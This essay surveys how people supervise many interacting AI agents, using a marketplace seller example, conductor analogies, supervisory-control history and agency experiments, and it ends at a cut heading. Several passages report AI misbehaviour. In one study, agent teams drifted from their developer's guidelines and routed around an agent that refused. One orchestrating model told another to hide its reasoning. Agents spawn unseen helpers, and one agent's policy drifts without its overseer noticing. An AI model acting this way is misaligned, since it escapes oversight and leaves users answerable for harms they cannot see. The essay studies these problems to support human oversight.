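# How people can supervise many interacting AI agents and still own the outcome

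## What it means to own the outcome of work done by many agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing a price, with little step-by-step instruction. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work, exchange messages or affect each other's results. One person can start such a system and be nominally in charge without doing any of the work or seeing most of it.

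*From Conversation to Orchestration* (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an online marketplace seller who uses a sales agent for listings and inquiries, along with agents for negotiation, refunds, reviews and pricing. One day the pricing agent misreads a competitor's discount and cuts the seller's prices. The negotiation agent, working from the new prices, offers buyers even steeper discounts, and the sales agent starts advertising them. To extend the example, suppose the seller cancels the orders that would lose money, the refunds agent pays the buyers back, and the review agent asks each annoyed buyer for a rating. All of this follows from one misreading, even though no agent broke an instruction.

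### Four things that come apart

Whether the seller "owns" this outcome depends on what "owns" means. Sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an event through one's own choice or action. Ownership over outcomes means regarding a result as one's own to understand, defend and answer for. Both are mental states that psychologists try to measure. Control is the ability to notice, redirect, stop or undo what the agents do. It is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on how the person in charge feels. Accountability is the duty of a person or organization to explain the outcome and bear its consequences, and it comes from laws, contracts and employers.

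A person can have any one of these without the rest. Suppose the prices fell overnight. The seller was asleep, had no alarm and blames the software, but still has to honour the sales, and so has accountability alone. An engineer at the marketplace had only control. She could have frozen the account at any moment, but she chose none of the prices, doesn't care about the shop and owes its buyers nothing. The seller's brother typed "be tougher" into the negotiation agent's settings the afternoon before and is now sure he caused everything, even if his instruction changed nothing. The woman who founded the shop sold it last year, but she writes to customers to apologise because she still thinks of its good name as hers.

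Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents running on the company's Claude models traded real belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents closed 186 deals without asking anyone to approve them, and one bought a man the exact snowboard he already owned. Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. After adjusting for the higher asking prices these employees had set, the researchers found that the instruction had no statistically significant effect on what they sold, what they got for it or what they paid. In parallel runs, the researchers randomly assigned some people a weaker model. The stronger model got about $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction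 is not the same as a sense of agency, and volunteers at an AI company don't represent the public, but the result suggests that a satisfied user isn't necessarily in control.

Psychologists define psychological ownership as the experience that an outcome is "mine", and *Vibe Interventions* (2026) traces it to perceived control, intimate knowledge and self-investment. In the survey behind *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents were less likely to be sure they could have done their high-ownership task without AI (42%) than their low-ownership task (63%). People lost the feeling of ownership when they could not understand what they had made, such as a codebase they could not follow, and they also lost the sense of responsibility for maintaining and defending the work. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), goals that an AI model wrote for people felt less like their own, and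 people who felt more ownership of a goal were more likely to begin acting on it. A seller who does not think of the prices as hers may therefore not check them.

A user can be accountable without any of this. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that a user who delegates a sale or a refund dispute gives the agent authority to bind them. In return, the law requires a human agent to be loyal, stay within the authority given, keep confidences, and be candid and diligent. An AI agent could close every deal while violating all of these duties. A human agent who did so would owe the user compensation, but software has no money to pay it, so the user is left with the deals and perhaps a complaint against whoever supplied the agents.

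### How agents fit together

How much the seller can see and change depends a good deal on how the agents connect. Schömbs and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. With a single agent, the seller talks to one program, which uses different tools to list, haggle and refund. In what they call a multi-body system, the seller gives several specialised agents their roles and talks to each directly. The agents work in parallel and share information, and the seller has to keep up with all of them. In a hierarchy, the seller talks only to a lead agent (often called an orchestrator), which divides the task among other agents and combines their results. In a decentralised network, agents and people deal with one another as peers, with no central coordinator.

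The hierarchy is a popular design because it saves the user effort. Magentic-One, for instance, has a lead agent that directs others specialised in browsing the web, handling files and writing code. But the seller now sees the team's work through the lead agent's summaries, so she won't know about a failure that they leave out. Summaries can also hide disagreements. Suppose the sales agent proposes a deep price cut to close a deal quickly, and the pricing agent, set up to protect margins, rejects it. If the lead agent settles the matter, the seller may never learn that there was a choice to make. If she settles every such disagreement herself, delegating the work saves her little effort.

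The team's structure can also change without the seller knowing. The sales agent might create an analysis agent she is unaware of, or bypass the lead agent and go to the review agent, and then she would be wrong about how her own team works. Schömbs and colleagues invented these cases to illustrate design problems. They compare the user to a composer, who sets the vision and leaves the arranging to others, while a related proposal compares the supervisor to an orchestra's conductor.

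### Supervising instead of doing

Engineers called this job "supervisory control" decades before language models. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to the way a manager gives staff general directives and receives summaries from them. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that measures the effects of its own actions and corrects them, as a thermostat does. The broader sense also covers a computer that turns commands into detailed actions without such feedback. An agent that changes a price, tracks sales and changes the price again fits the strict definition well.

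The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. The supervisor makes small adjustments constantly while monitoring, intervenes and gives new instructions less often, and applies lessons to planning only at long intervals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes much the same cycle for AI systems, but adds that an overseer who cannot deal with a risk can pass it to someone who can, such as the developer.

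Sheridan and Hennessy already described one supervisor directing many lower-level controllers, and said plainly that this person cannot be aware of everything at once. They asked for a system that gives the supervisor only the information a given decision needs and draws attention to failures. They also warned that how much a supervisor checks depends on how trustworthy the machine seems, which may have little to do with how trustworthy it is.

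People often describe the supervisor as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them more clearly by what happens if the human does nothing. The human is in the loop if nothing goes out, and on the loop if the output goes out anyway but the human could have prevented or changed it. The seller is in the loop if no discount above 20% takes effect until she clicks "approve", and on the loop if she has ten minutes to cancel a discount. She could also read the logs every Friday, which changes only later discounts, or set a minimum price before the agents start. Baum and Laux count both of these as being on the loop, and think that limits set in advance may still work where agents act too fast for anyone to watch. A minimum price would have contained the overnight disaster while the seller slept, so it is real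 control, even though it probably feels like very little.

The gate has the opposite weakness, because a compulsory click counts as a gate even if the person clicks without thinking. People who face one request after another do stop paying attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses as "approval fatigue". A gate also fails if the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that the person has then been notified but has exercised no control.

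Even if the seller has a proper switch and plenty of time, she may be unable to use the switch. Writing about chemical plants and autopilots, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves the operator to watch that the machine works and to take over when it does not. Both jobs get harder as the machine gets better. Skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may take over as a beginner, just when an unusual problem calls for more skill than average. Decisions also depend on a mental picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it, but someone who must step in at once has to act without it.

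Watching is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer has the job because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training people.

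Mitchell and colleagues think nearly all of this carries over to AI agents. The vigilance argument seems to fit least well, because it concerns screens where almost nothing happens, while agents produce far more output than a supervisor can read. The arguments about skill and about the mental picture fit better. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They describe the evidence for lasting damage to people's oversight skills as still emerging, and much of it concerns people using a single assistant. People may lose ownership as well as skill. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" next to deskilling among the signs of alienation from automated work.

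### When one machine becomes many

All of that would be true of a single agent. With several, the seller has more to watch, and the amount grows faster than the number of agents. Five agents that can all message each other form 10 possible pairs; a hundred form 4,950. The seller needs some idea of what each agent does and how the agents affect one another. Because they run in parallel, an instruction to one may arrive after another has acted on outdated information. For example, the pricing agent can be back on the right price while the advertisements are still running.

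Errors travel along these connections, and *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates three things a receiving agent can do: pass an error on, correct it, or override an answer that was right. So adding an agent to check the others can also add mistakes. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that looking only at final answers hides this. They measured how individual agents respond to faulty input and used the measurements to predict how far errors would spread through six kinds of agent workflow. Predictions and results had a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match in order), compared with 0.47 for a method that skipped the agent-by-agent model. That is encouraging for engineers who can run controlled tests on their agents, but the seller has only a sales chart, which looks excellent because the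 negotiation agent is closing more deals than ever. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in process plants, where automatic controls compensate for a fault and so hide it until it is out of control.

Some results come from the agents' combined work rather than from any single agent. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks asked for consulting proposals in situations where profit conflicted with the behaviour guidelines that the model's developer had published. The teams' work scored higher on business goals and lower on the guidelines. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed every case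 in which an agent had refused the job. An AI model did the scoring, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found the same gap. The researchers designed the tasks to create this conflict and do not claim that every model behaves this way.

The transcripts suggest that this happens partly because agents with a narrow part of the task lose sight of constraints that apply to the whole. Also, if one agent refuses to take part, the others stop emailing it and send their contributions to agents that are still working. The objection then drops out of the correspondence without any agent overruling it, and the agent that writes the final proposal is less likely to refuse.

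Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had anticipated this kind of difficulty two years earlier in *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* (Tamkin, 2024). He noted that research on overseeing AI usually focuses on the risk that a model will be too capable for its overseer to follow. He was worried about a problem that can arise even without such a model. A person might understand every agent and still not understand the "virtual organization" they form, in which each does specialised work at the same time. The seller could read the logs of the pricing, negotiation and sales agents and find each agent's actions sensible given the information it had, but she would see the loss only when she compared the logs.

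Tamkin proposed a line of research and had no results yet. He wanted tests of how well people supervise agents as the agents get faster and more numerous, and of how easily people can take back control. To do so, the seller would have to stop the advertisements, restore the prices and withdraw the open offers, in an order that keeps one agent from undoing a correction made to another. The seller could not withdraw offers that buyers had already accepted.

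## The proposal that a supervisor should act like an orchestra conductor

An orchestra conductor makes no sound during a concert and could not play most of the instruments well, but still shapes what the audience hears. Under the proposal, a supervisor would similarly direct a group of AI agents as a whole, without doing or approving each piece of work.

In its strongest form, the proposal gives the supervisor five jobs. The marketplace seller would set the goal, such as clearing her winter stock by March without selling anything below cost. She would assign the parts, deciding which agent may set prices and which may only quote them. She would set the pace, perhaps by allowing one price change a day and holding back advertisements for an hour after each change. While the agents worked, she would monitor the overall result by watching her total profit instead of reading every conversation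 with a buyer. She would intervene only when something seemed wrong.

The best argument for this is that one person doesn't have time to direct many agents individually. If every agent needs two minutes of attention an hour, thirty agents use up the hour. *OrchVis* (2025), a design in which a lead agent reports to a person, cites earlier research showing that the effort of directing groups of agents one by one grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. It also cites user studies in which people preferred to work through a lead agent, though people can prefer an arrangement that leaves them with less control. A second argument is that some failures, like the seller's overnight loss, show up only in the combined result. A supervisor who acts like a conductor might also keep a kind of ownership. De Caro and Palazzolo (2023), in *A Conductor's Leadership*, describe conductors as leaders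 who imprint their signature on the final outcome, although other people produce every note. It takes experiments to find out whether giving orders preserves a feeling of responsibility.

### From managers to machines

Writers on management compared managers to conductors long before there were AI agents to supervise. *The Maestro Myth of Managing* (Mintzberg, 2019) collects some of the classic versions. Peter Drucker wrote in 1954 that a conductor only interprets a score that someone else composed, while a manager has to be both composer and conductor. The Swedish economist Sune Carlson pictured chief executives as conductors before he studied them, but afterwards he was inclined to see them as puppets with hundreds of people pulling the strings. A supervisor who spends the day answering agents' requests for approval is more like Carlson's puppet than Drucker's conductor.

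In September 2001, the University of Kassel invited about 60 scientists and musicians to its *International Workshop on Human Supervision and Control in Engineering and Music*, an early application of the comparison to the supervision of machines. Thomas Sheridan, who had helped to define supervisory control, wrote up his contribution for *From Muscles to Music*, a collection edited by Borys and Wittenberg (2003). He replaced "computer" in the usual definition of supervisory control with "information processor, living or artificial", so that a conductor counts as a supervisor. The conductor directs a player, whose conscious mind directs a half-automatic nervous system, which moves the bow. Sheridan admitted that the connection looked far-fetched at first, and recalled that two colleagues had invented the title "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion" to mock people who applied one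 theory to everything.

Sheridan used an engineering model to explain music, the reverse of today's conductor analogy. Inagaki and Stahre (2004), in *Human supervision and control in engineering and music*, made the same comparison and gave equal attention to the differences. *Human-technology interaction and music perception and performance* compares a conductor's hand movements with a plant operator's controls, since both are immediate means to a distant end, and reports measurements of how a professional conductor's gestures fitted the lead violinist's bowing in the opening of Beethoven's Fifth. The researchers hoped that the two fields would learn from each other and that such work would inspire better designs for systems of people and machines.

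Defence writers have described much the same role, often using other images. An op-ed from the think tank CNAS (2015) argued that as a swarm of robots grows, people have to control the swarm as a whole instead of micromanaging its members. The fuller text in War on the Rocks lists several ways to do this. Commanders can write a detailed plan and let the swarm adapt it, set a task such as finding enemy targets and let the machines choose the method, or adjust only the goals and preferences that drive the machines' behaviour. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* adds that steering each drone centrally conflicts with US Air Force doctrine, because it does not allow for giving a group its mission and letting the group work out the rest.

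The Strategy Bridge's *Lombardi's War* (2017) compares the corporal who will command a robot swarm to an American football quarterback calling plays, while George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) compares the robots to a herd. In Defense News' *How Europe's next-generation combat jet aims to catch the AI wave* (2024), an Airbus engineer says the pilot of a planned European fighter will become a "mission operator" who gives accompanying drones a high-level task and boundaries within which they can act alone. These images give the human quite different roles, since a quarterback is on the field and can be hurt, while a shepherd does not expect the sheep to understand the plan.

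Most of them rest on a practical division of labour. Cummings, How and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that planning software allocates tasks and routes faster than a person can but copes badly with events its designers did not foresee, so the operator directs it through goals and contributes experience. The obvious military objection is that an enemy can easily disable a conductor. In a scenario from another article in War on the Rocks, the side that lets one person operate many drones cannot adapt when the situation changes, and its centralised control is a single point of failure. The opposing swarm keeps working while its links to human operators are jammed, which helps it in battle but creates a serious problem if someone wants to call it off.

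### When software is the conductor

The terminology has since become confusing. In *The future of agentic coding*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) uses "conducting" to mean that a developer works closely with one agent and checks each step, like a conductor guiding a soloist, and "orchestrating" to mean that a developer hands tasks to a fleet of agents and reviews the finished work. By these definitions, a supervisor of many agents is an orchestrator, not a conductor. But later in the same post, Osmani calls the engineer in charge of a whole team of agents "the conductor of the orchestra", and he has to explain that a product named Conductor is an orchestration tool.

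Osmani's distinction between a conductor and an orchestrator is useful for showing when the human acts. The conductor is busy nearly the whole time the agent is working. The orchestrator works hard writing a good specification beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards, but has little to do in between. This suits the musical meaning of "orchestrator", someone who decides which instruments play what and has usually finished before the first rehearsal. Osmani expects people to move between the roles, returning to conducting when an agent gets stuck.

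Schömbs and colleagues give the human a more distant role, as a "composer" who leaves the lead agent to direct the other agents. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), the conductor is a language model that writes instructions for other models. Sometimes it has one model plan, another carry out the plan and others check it; for simple factual questions it skips collaboration. It sometimes hands its role to a more powerful model, which then devises the subtasks and directs the rest. In one case, a small version of the Conductor treated a user's constraint on the answer as a rule for the models and told the first one to hide its reasoning, which made it harder for them to work together.

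So a person who appoints a software conductor may not know who is conducting, or what has happened to the original instruction. Human supervision can also become optional. The system in *Neural Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) selects agents autonomously, and offers a dashboard for approving or overriding its choices as an option for safety-critical uses. NextGen Defense's *Voice-Controlled Drone Swarm* describes a US defence competition that calls the software between the operator and the drones an "Orchestrator", though that software is meant to carry the operator's commands.

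Under this arrangement the seller still fixes the intent, but the lead agent assigns the parts, sets the pace and does most of the listening. There are decent reasons to accept this. In a question-answering experiment, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) found that people did poorly at choosing among several assisting agents, so the seller may assign parts poorly too. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) favours hierarchies because they localise responsibility and make oversight manageable, whereas agents that deal with each other as peers are harder to audit. However, the 2025 paper also warns that strategies for orchestrating agents can greatly overestimate performance and underestimate costs, so a software conductor needs checking too.

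The hierarchy assigns responsibility to a program, which can't bear it. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) instead holds that the engineers who orchestrate agents own the remaining risk and make the final decision to deploy. Audiences seldom blame a composer for a bad performance, but the seller's buyers would blame her for bad work. She is therefore liable as a conductor would be, even though she is as far from the work as a composer.

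### What the seller needs from the interface

Schömbs and colleagues identify six design challenges in systems where a lead agent stands between the user and the other agents. Each challenge implies something the interface has to provide. The researchers offer their suggestions as ideas for designers and have not tested them on users.

The lead agent makes it hard for the seller to see what the team is doing, so the interface needs two views. One is a simple chat where she states a task. The other is a detailed view she can open when needed to assign roles, set constraints and watch what the agents tell each other. She could not follow the detailed view with a hundred agents, so Schömbs and colleagues suggest grouping the agents and showing them in an organisation chart. The seller could hold short check-ins with the lead agent and go directly to the agent in charge of a group when she wanted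 to.

Agents also work in parallel and do not necessarily wait for her. Existing tools mostly offer ways to pause. In Magentic-UI, a chat interface for a ready-made team of agents, the user can click into the live view of a web browser and take over from the agent using it. LangGraph Studio lets developers insert a stop before an agent uses a tool. These methods may not be enough when several agents browse the web while others write code. The seller needs to see the parallel threads of work, and to halt or reprioritise one without disrupting the others. It would also help her to see which agents have received her latest instruction.

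The third challenge, "emergent complexity", covers teams that change shape and errors that cascade through them. A hierarchy can grow wider, when the lead agent takes on more agents, or deeper, when those agents acquire their own teams. The interface has to show new agents and new permissions when they appear, and let the seller trace how a decision developed, step in, and constrain the agents. A log of everything the agents did is useful for investigating an accident, but Schömbs and colleagues want simpler tools that ordinary users could use to prevent one.

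Agents with different goals will conflict, and the seller needs to see the important disagreements without having to settle them all. One idea is to show her the agents' negotiation in a "roundtable view". Another is to let her define in advance which disputes the lead agent may resolve, treating financial losses differently from ethical harms.

In a chapter of the volume that Borys and Wittenberg edited, Toshiyuki Inagaki gives a safety reason for letting software settle some conflicts by itself. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali began an emergency climb after a terrain alarm, but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki thought automatic retraction could have prevented the accident. Pilots are very unlikely to want full thrust and speed brakes together, so software could retract the brakes without asking. Similarly, the seller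 could let her agents withdraw any advertisement that no longer matches the price, and still decide the price herself.

To supervise the team, a supervisor needs a reasonable understanding of each agent, each group and how they work together. Schömbs and colleagues propose cards that list a whole group's tasks and permissions, since people can already infer a good deal from a label like "the finance team". Names and cartoon characters can mislead people. In their example, a cheerful sales agent called Piggy has secure access to buyers' details, but the user thinks Piggy can't do the job and turns to Paul, the pricing agent, who looks like a strategist. The interface should show permissions at least as prominently as personality.

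The last challenge is knowing how far to trust each agent. If the seller talks only to the lead agent, how it communicates may determine how much she trusts the whole team. A fluent lead agent could keep her confident while the agents below it fail, and one expensive pricing mistake could make her give up on agents that work well. She needs a way to judge each agent separately, and she needs to see reports of failures lower down even when the lead agent has marked them as resolved.

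### Where agents differ from musicians

An orchestra's score sets in advance what everyone plays and when, whereas agents usually get a description of the goal and work out their parts as they go. The nearest thing to a score is the kind of specification Osmani recommends, with acceptance criteria that define when a task is finished. Even a good specification usually leaves open what each agent will do when another changes course. The seller could write "match competitors' prices" and "close deals quickly" without noticing that together they permit a disaster.

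Mintzberg, who once spent a day watching a conductor rehearse, thinks that conductors do most of their managing before the concert, when they choose the music and blend the players into a whole. During the performance the musicians barely look up. *The "Parsimonious" Conductor?* (Coblence, Sardais and Lortie, 2020), which draws on observation and interviews, likewise concludes that conductors can avoid over-leading because the orchestra's own discipline supports them. If so, conductors can intervene selectively only after a lot of preparation, and a supervisor who copies their restraint without the preparation is not supervising.

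The seller can hold a rehearsal of sorts by running her agents on a copy of the shop with last month's customers, but the results will not stay valid for long. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that an agent's behaviour can change between uses because the developer updates the model, the agent gains new tools, or its memory changes its priorities. The seller would have to rehearse again after each change, and she may not hear about all of them.

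A conductor also hears everyone at once, so the conductor and the other players notice within a second if a trumpet comes in early. Agents, by contrast, leave text in separate logs at different times. Industrial control rooms had a similar problem. In their preface, Borys and Wittenberg note that operators who moved there from the shop floor lost the sound, vibration and smell of the machines, and they hoped that multimedia and music would restore the contact. A supervisor of agents has no combined signal unless somebody designs one. For the seller, it might be a running estimate of profit that includes every open offer. That estimate would have dropped as soon as the negotiation agent began undercutting the wrong price, so it would have been a better signal than the sales chart, which was rising.

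Musicians answer for their own playing, and a poor player can lose a reputation or a job. An agent has no reputation or job to lose in any sense that would compensate a buyer. This difference affects how much control a leader should give up. In Eastman School of Music's *Management by waving (sticks) around*, Roger Nierenberg, who directed the Jacksonville Symphony for 14 years, says that players need to feel ownership of the work, so the leader must cede some control. He wants enthusiasm and fresh thinking, which nobody can order people to have. That reason does not apply to software. The seller cedes control because her attention is limited, and the agents do not take on any ownership she gives up.

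Finally, agents may create further agents while they work, whereas an orchestra's players don't add members on their own. PMI's *What does a conductor of an orchestra actually do?* explains that in most professional orchestras the music director has final authority to choose the winner of an audition or reject every candidate. To keep a conductor's authority over who joins the team, the seller would need to limit how many agents it can create and require her approval before any new agent gets access to money or customers.

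Of these differences, missing rehearsals and uncontrolled recruitment are the easiest to fix, because they depend on how people set up the system. Engineers can also work on better specifications and a good combined signal, although these are harder to achieve. An agent will still not be answerable for its work, whatever interface the supervisor uses.

### Supervisor or teammate

Another proposal makes the human one of the players instead of the conductor. Tsamados and colleagues (2024) prefer to think of control as something that people and AI systems achieve as a team, not through human supervision alone. A short position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Toward User-Orchestrated Human–Multi-Agent Teams for Co-Creation*, applies the idea to creative work. It argues against systems that reduce people to writing prompts and judging results, and proposes that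 people work alongside the agents and keep the ability to bring the team back to the purpose of the work. The paper draws on the researchers' earlier study of how professional designers form and run such teams.

The "teammate" framing has an advantage over the conductor framing, which assumes that the supervisor knows at the start what the result should be. Designers often find out what they want by making something and disliking it. A supervisor who is working on the material will notice that the purpose has changed, which one who only sees the result may miss. The paper still gives the user a privileged role, though, so its "teammate" is more like a conductor who also plays.

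*OrchVis* rejects the stronger version, in which the human is just another agent in the system, and argues that the human should take the lead and work at a strategic level. Schömbs and colleagues discuss a "one-among-many" effect, in which people facing a group of seemingly coordinated agents may feel disoriented or lose some of their sense of agency. A person also can't share blame with five programs the way people on a team can share it with each other.

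Lou and colleagues object that when an agent revises its own plans, a human can share its awareness of the situation and still lose control of the agent. Research on teams often starts from "shared situation awareness", which means that the members notice the same relevant things, understand them in compatible ways and expect similar developments. Normally this helps them act together, and they correct any differences by talking to each other. With an agent that revises its own plans, the human may see coherent results, agree with the agent's account of where things stand and conclude that oversight is working, even though the policy that produces the results has drifted. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling".

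Suppose the seller and her pricing agent agree every morning on an accurate picture of current prices, stock and likely demand. Over several weeks, the agent has learned from her approvals to favour quick sales over margin. This doesn't appear in the morning reports because each price was defensible. She and the agent share an understanding of the shop, but she has lost control of how the agent sets prices. Talking more would not necessarily help. Lou and colleagues think that repeated interaction can reinforce a drift as easily as correct it, since the agent learns from her reactions, and her reactions depend on what the agent showed her.

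The objection applies equally to a conductor, who may hear a fine performance while the players gradually drift to another interpretation. Lou and colleagues propose handing over authority in stages. The agent would need new permission before it extended a plan beyond the original task, committed resources irreversibly or passed subtasks to outside systems. It would also have to show its intermediate goals, the trade-offs it was making and what had caused it to revise the plan. These requirements are sensible, but the case for them is theoretical, because the paper is a commentary with no experiment. It also covers only one person working with one agent. Lou and colleagues expect teams to be harder, because the agents' expectations may differ from each other's as well as from the human's. The seller could agree with the pricing agent about next week and with the negotiation agent about today's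 buyers, and still not know what the two agents would do together.

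## Experiments on how responsible people feel when others act for them

The conductor framing depends on a person being able to direct work without doing it and still regard the result as hers. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have tested a smaller version of this idea by measuring how strongly people feel they caused something that another person or a machine did. Few of their experiments involved AI agents, and a typical session lasted about an hour. But the experiments are useful because the researchers know how much control each participant had and can compare it with what the participant felt.

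### Two ways to measure a feeling

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how much control they had or how responsible they felt. But people know what they are supposed to say, so someone who has just hurt a stranger may report feeling responsible because it would look bad not to.

Researchers use intentional binding to try to measure people's sense of agency without asking them how responsible they feel. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, the two events seem closer together than when the movement is involuntary, for example when a magnetic pulse to the brain moves the finger. In a typical experiment, the tone follows after a few hundred milliseconds, and participants estimate the delay, which varies from trial to trial. Researchers treat a shorter average estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Few participants would guess that a time estimate is related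 to responsibility, so they have little reason to adjust it.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures on 13 people who supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the participant or the autopilot had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to engage it. A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. The trials came in four blocks, in random order. The participant did all three jobs in one block, while the autopilot chose the heading in another, chose and entered it in a third, and did everything in the fourth. The more the autopilot did, the longer people judged the interval between engagement and message, and the less they said they had caused the manoeuvre. Within each person, the two measures had an average correlation of −0.84. This is less informative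 than its size suggests, because each correlation rests on four points, one per level of automation, and any two measures that move steadily in opposite directions will correlate strongly.

The most useful comparison for a supervisor is between choosing a heading and only engaging one that the autopilot had chosen and entered. In both cases the participant pressed the same button, and nothing happened until she did. She still felt less like the cause when she only pressed the button. If this carries over to AI agents, a marketplace seller who spends the day clicking "approve" may have little sense of having set any of the prices, even though she can veto every one.

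Losing the sense of agency might matter for safety as well as morale. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, researchers have proposed that this loss is one reason operators fail to retake control when automation breaks down. This is still only a proposal, and Berberian and colleagues left it to later research to find out whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

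### Giving orders

In the flight simulator, the machine made the decisions. Supervisors of AI agents more often decide while something else acts. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied this arrangement with electric shocks. They recruited 36 women in groups of three, and each woman took a turn as commander, executor and victim. The executor pressed one key to give the victim a painful shock or another to spare her. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after either key press. In one condition, the executor chose and the commander only watched. In the other, the commander stood beside the executor and told her which key to press. Each shock earned the executor five cents, and the commander also earned five cents if she had ordered it.

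Earlier work had shown that people who follow orders feel less agency. Caspar and colleagues wanted to know whether the lost agency passes to the commander, so that somebody at least feels they caused the shock, or simply disappears. They called the first hypothesis "socially optimistic" and the second "socially pessimistic".

| Role in Experiment 1 | Average estimated interval | Responsibility rating |
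|---|---|---|
| Executor, choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Executor, following orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander, only watching | 475 ms | not reported |

The real intervals averaged 500 milliseconds, and the estimates cover trials with and without a shock. When commanders gave the orders, they judged the interval almost exactly as they did when they had no say. A statistical test favoured "no difference" by about four to one over a difference of the size the researchers had previously found in executors. The pessimists were right by this measure, but the same commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5%, which was not significantly lower than the rating people gave when they chose and acted themselves.

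The comparison was flawed because executors pressed a key while commanders spoke, so binding may just require a finger movement. For Experiment 2, the researchers recruited 33 more women and gave the commander her own keyboard. Her keypress put an order on the executor's screen, and the commander estimated the time from that keypress to the tone. The executor either had to obey the order, had to obey a version that the computer had scrambled at random, or was free to ignore it. The commanders' estimates, corrected for the real delays, did not differ significantly between these conditions. Their responsibility ratings did, at 90% when the executor had to obey, 64% when the computer scrambled the order and 42% when the executor could refuse.

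This removes the simplest objection but doesn't settle the matter. The commander's interval included the executor's reaction time, so it was longer and more variable than the intervals people usually judge in such experiments. Every participant also knew that she would play all three roles, which may have spread the feeling of responsibility across the roles. And no commander in Experiment 2 triggered the shock directly with her own key, so the result shows that the power to decide added no measurable binding, but not that there was no binding to begin with.

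Commanders' ratings of their own responsibility did not track their influence over the outcome. When the computer scrambled the orders, the instruction on the screen matched the commander's choice half of the time, as expected by chance with two options. The commander knew she had no influence over whether the victim got a shock, but she still rated herself 64% responsible. When executors were free to refuse, they went against the order on only about a third of trials, so the commander usually got what she had asked for, yet her rating was much lower. Money may explain some of this, since commanders earned nothing in that condition. But commanders also seem to have considered whether another person had made a choice, rather than how much influence they themselves had. It is hard to say which condition is more like supervising AI agents. A supervisor could feel responsible for output she can't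 affect because there is nobody else to blame, or she could feel less responsible because the agent seems to have made its own choice.

### Why the measures disagree

Caspar and colleagues suspect that social pressure explains the commanders' high ratings, because commanders know they should feel responsible and so report that they do. That is possible, but the ratings could also be sincere. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) uses an older distinction between the feeling of causing an event, which comes with a movement and needs no reflection, and the judgement of being in control, which people form when they think about it. On this view, time estimates reflect the feeling and ratings reflect the judgement. A commander who ordered a shock is right to judge herself responsible, but she may lack the feeling that normally comes with performing the action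 herself.

For owning an outcome, judging that you are responsible probably matters more than feeling that you caused it. A seller who knows that a botched refund is hers to fix can fix it whether or not it felt like her doing. But knowing this might not change how people behave. In Experiment 1, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they gave when they chose and acted themselves (29.2), despite their high ratings. The pattern reversed in Experiment 2, where participants gave 36.3 shocks themselves and ordered 31.3.

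The researchers had not predicted the reversal. They point out that victims in Experiment 1 could see who had made each decision, while victims in Experiment 2 never knew whether the executor was obeying or choosing. An executor who wanted the five cents could therefore let the victim think the commander had ordered it. The researchers came up with this explanation afterwards, so it still needs testing. If people behave worse when nobody can trace a decision to them, a record of which human set each goal and approved each exception could do more good than an interface that makes supervisors feel involved.

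### Longer chains

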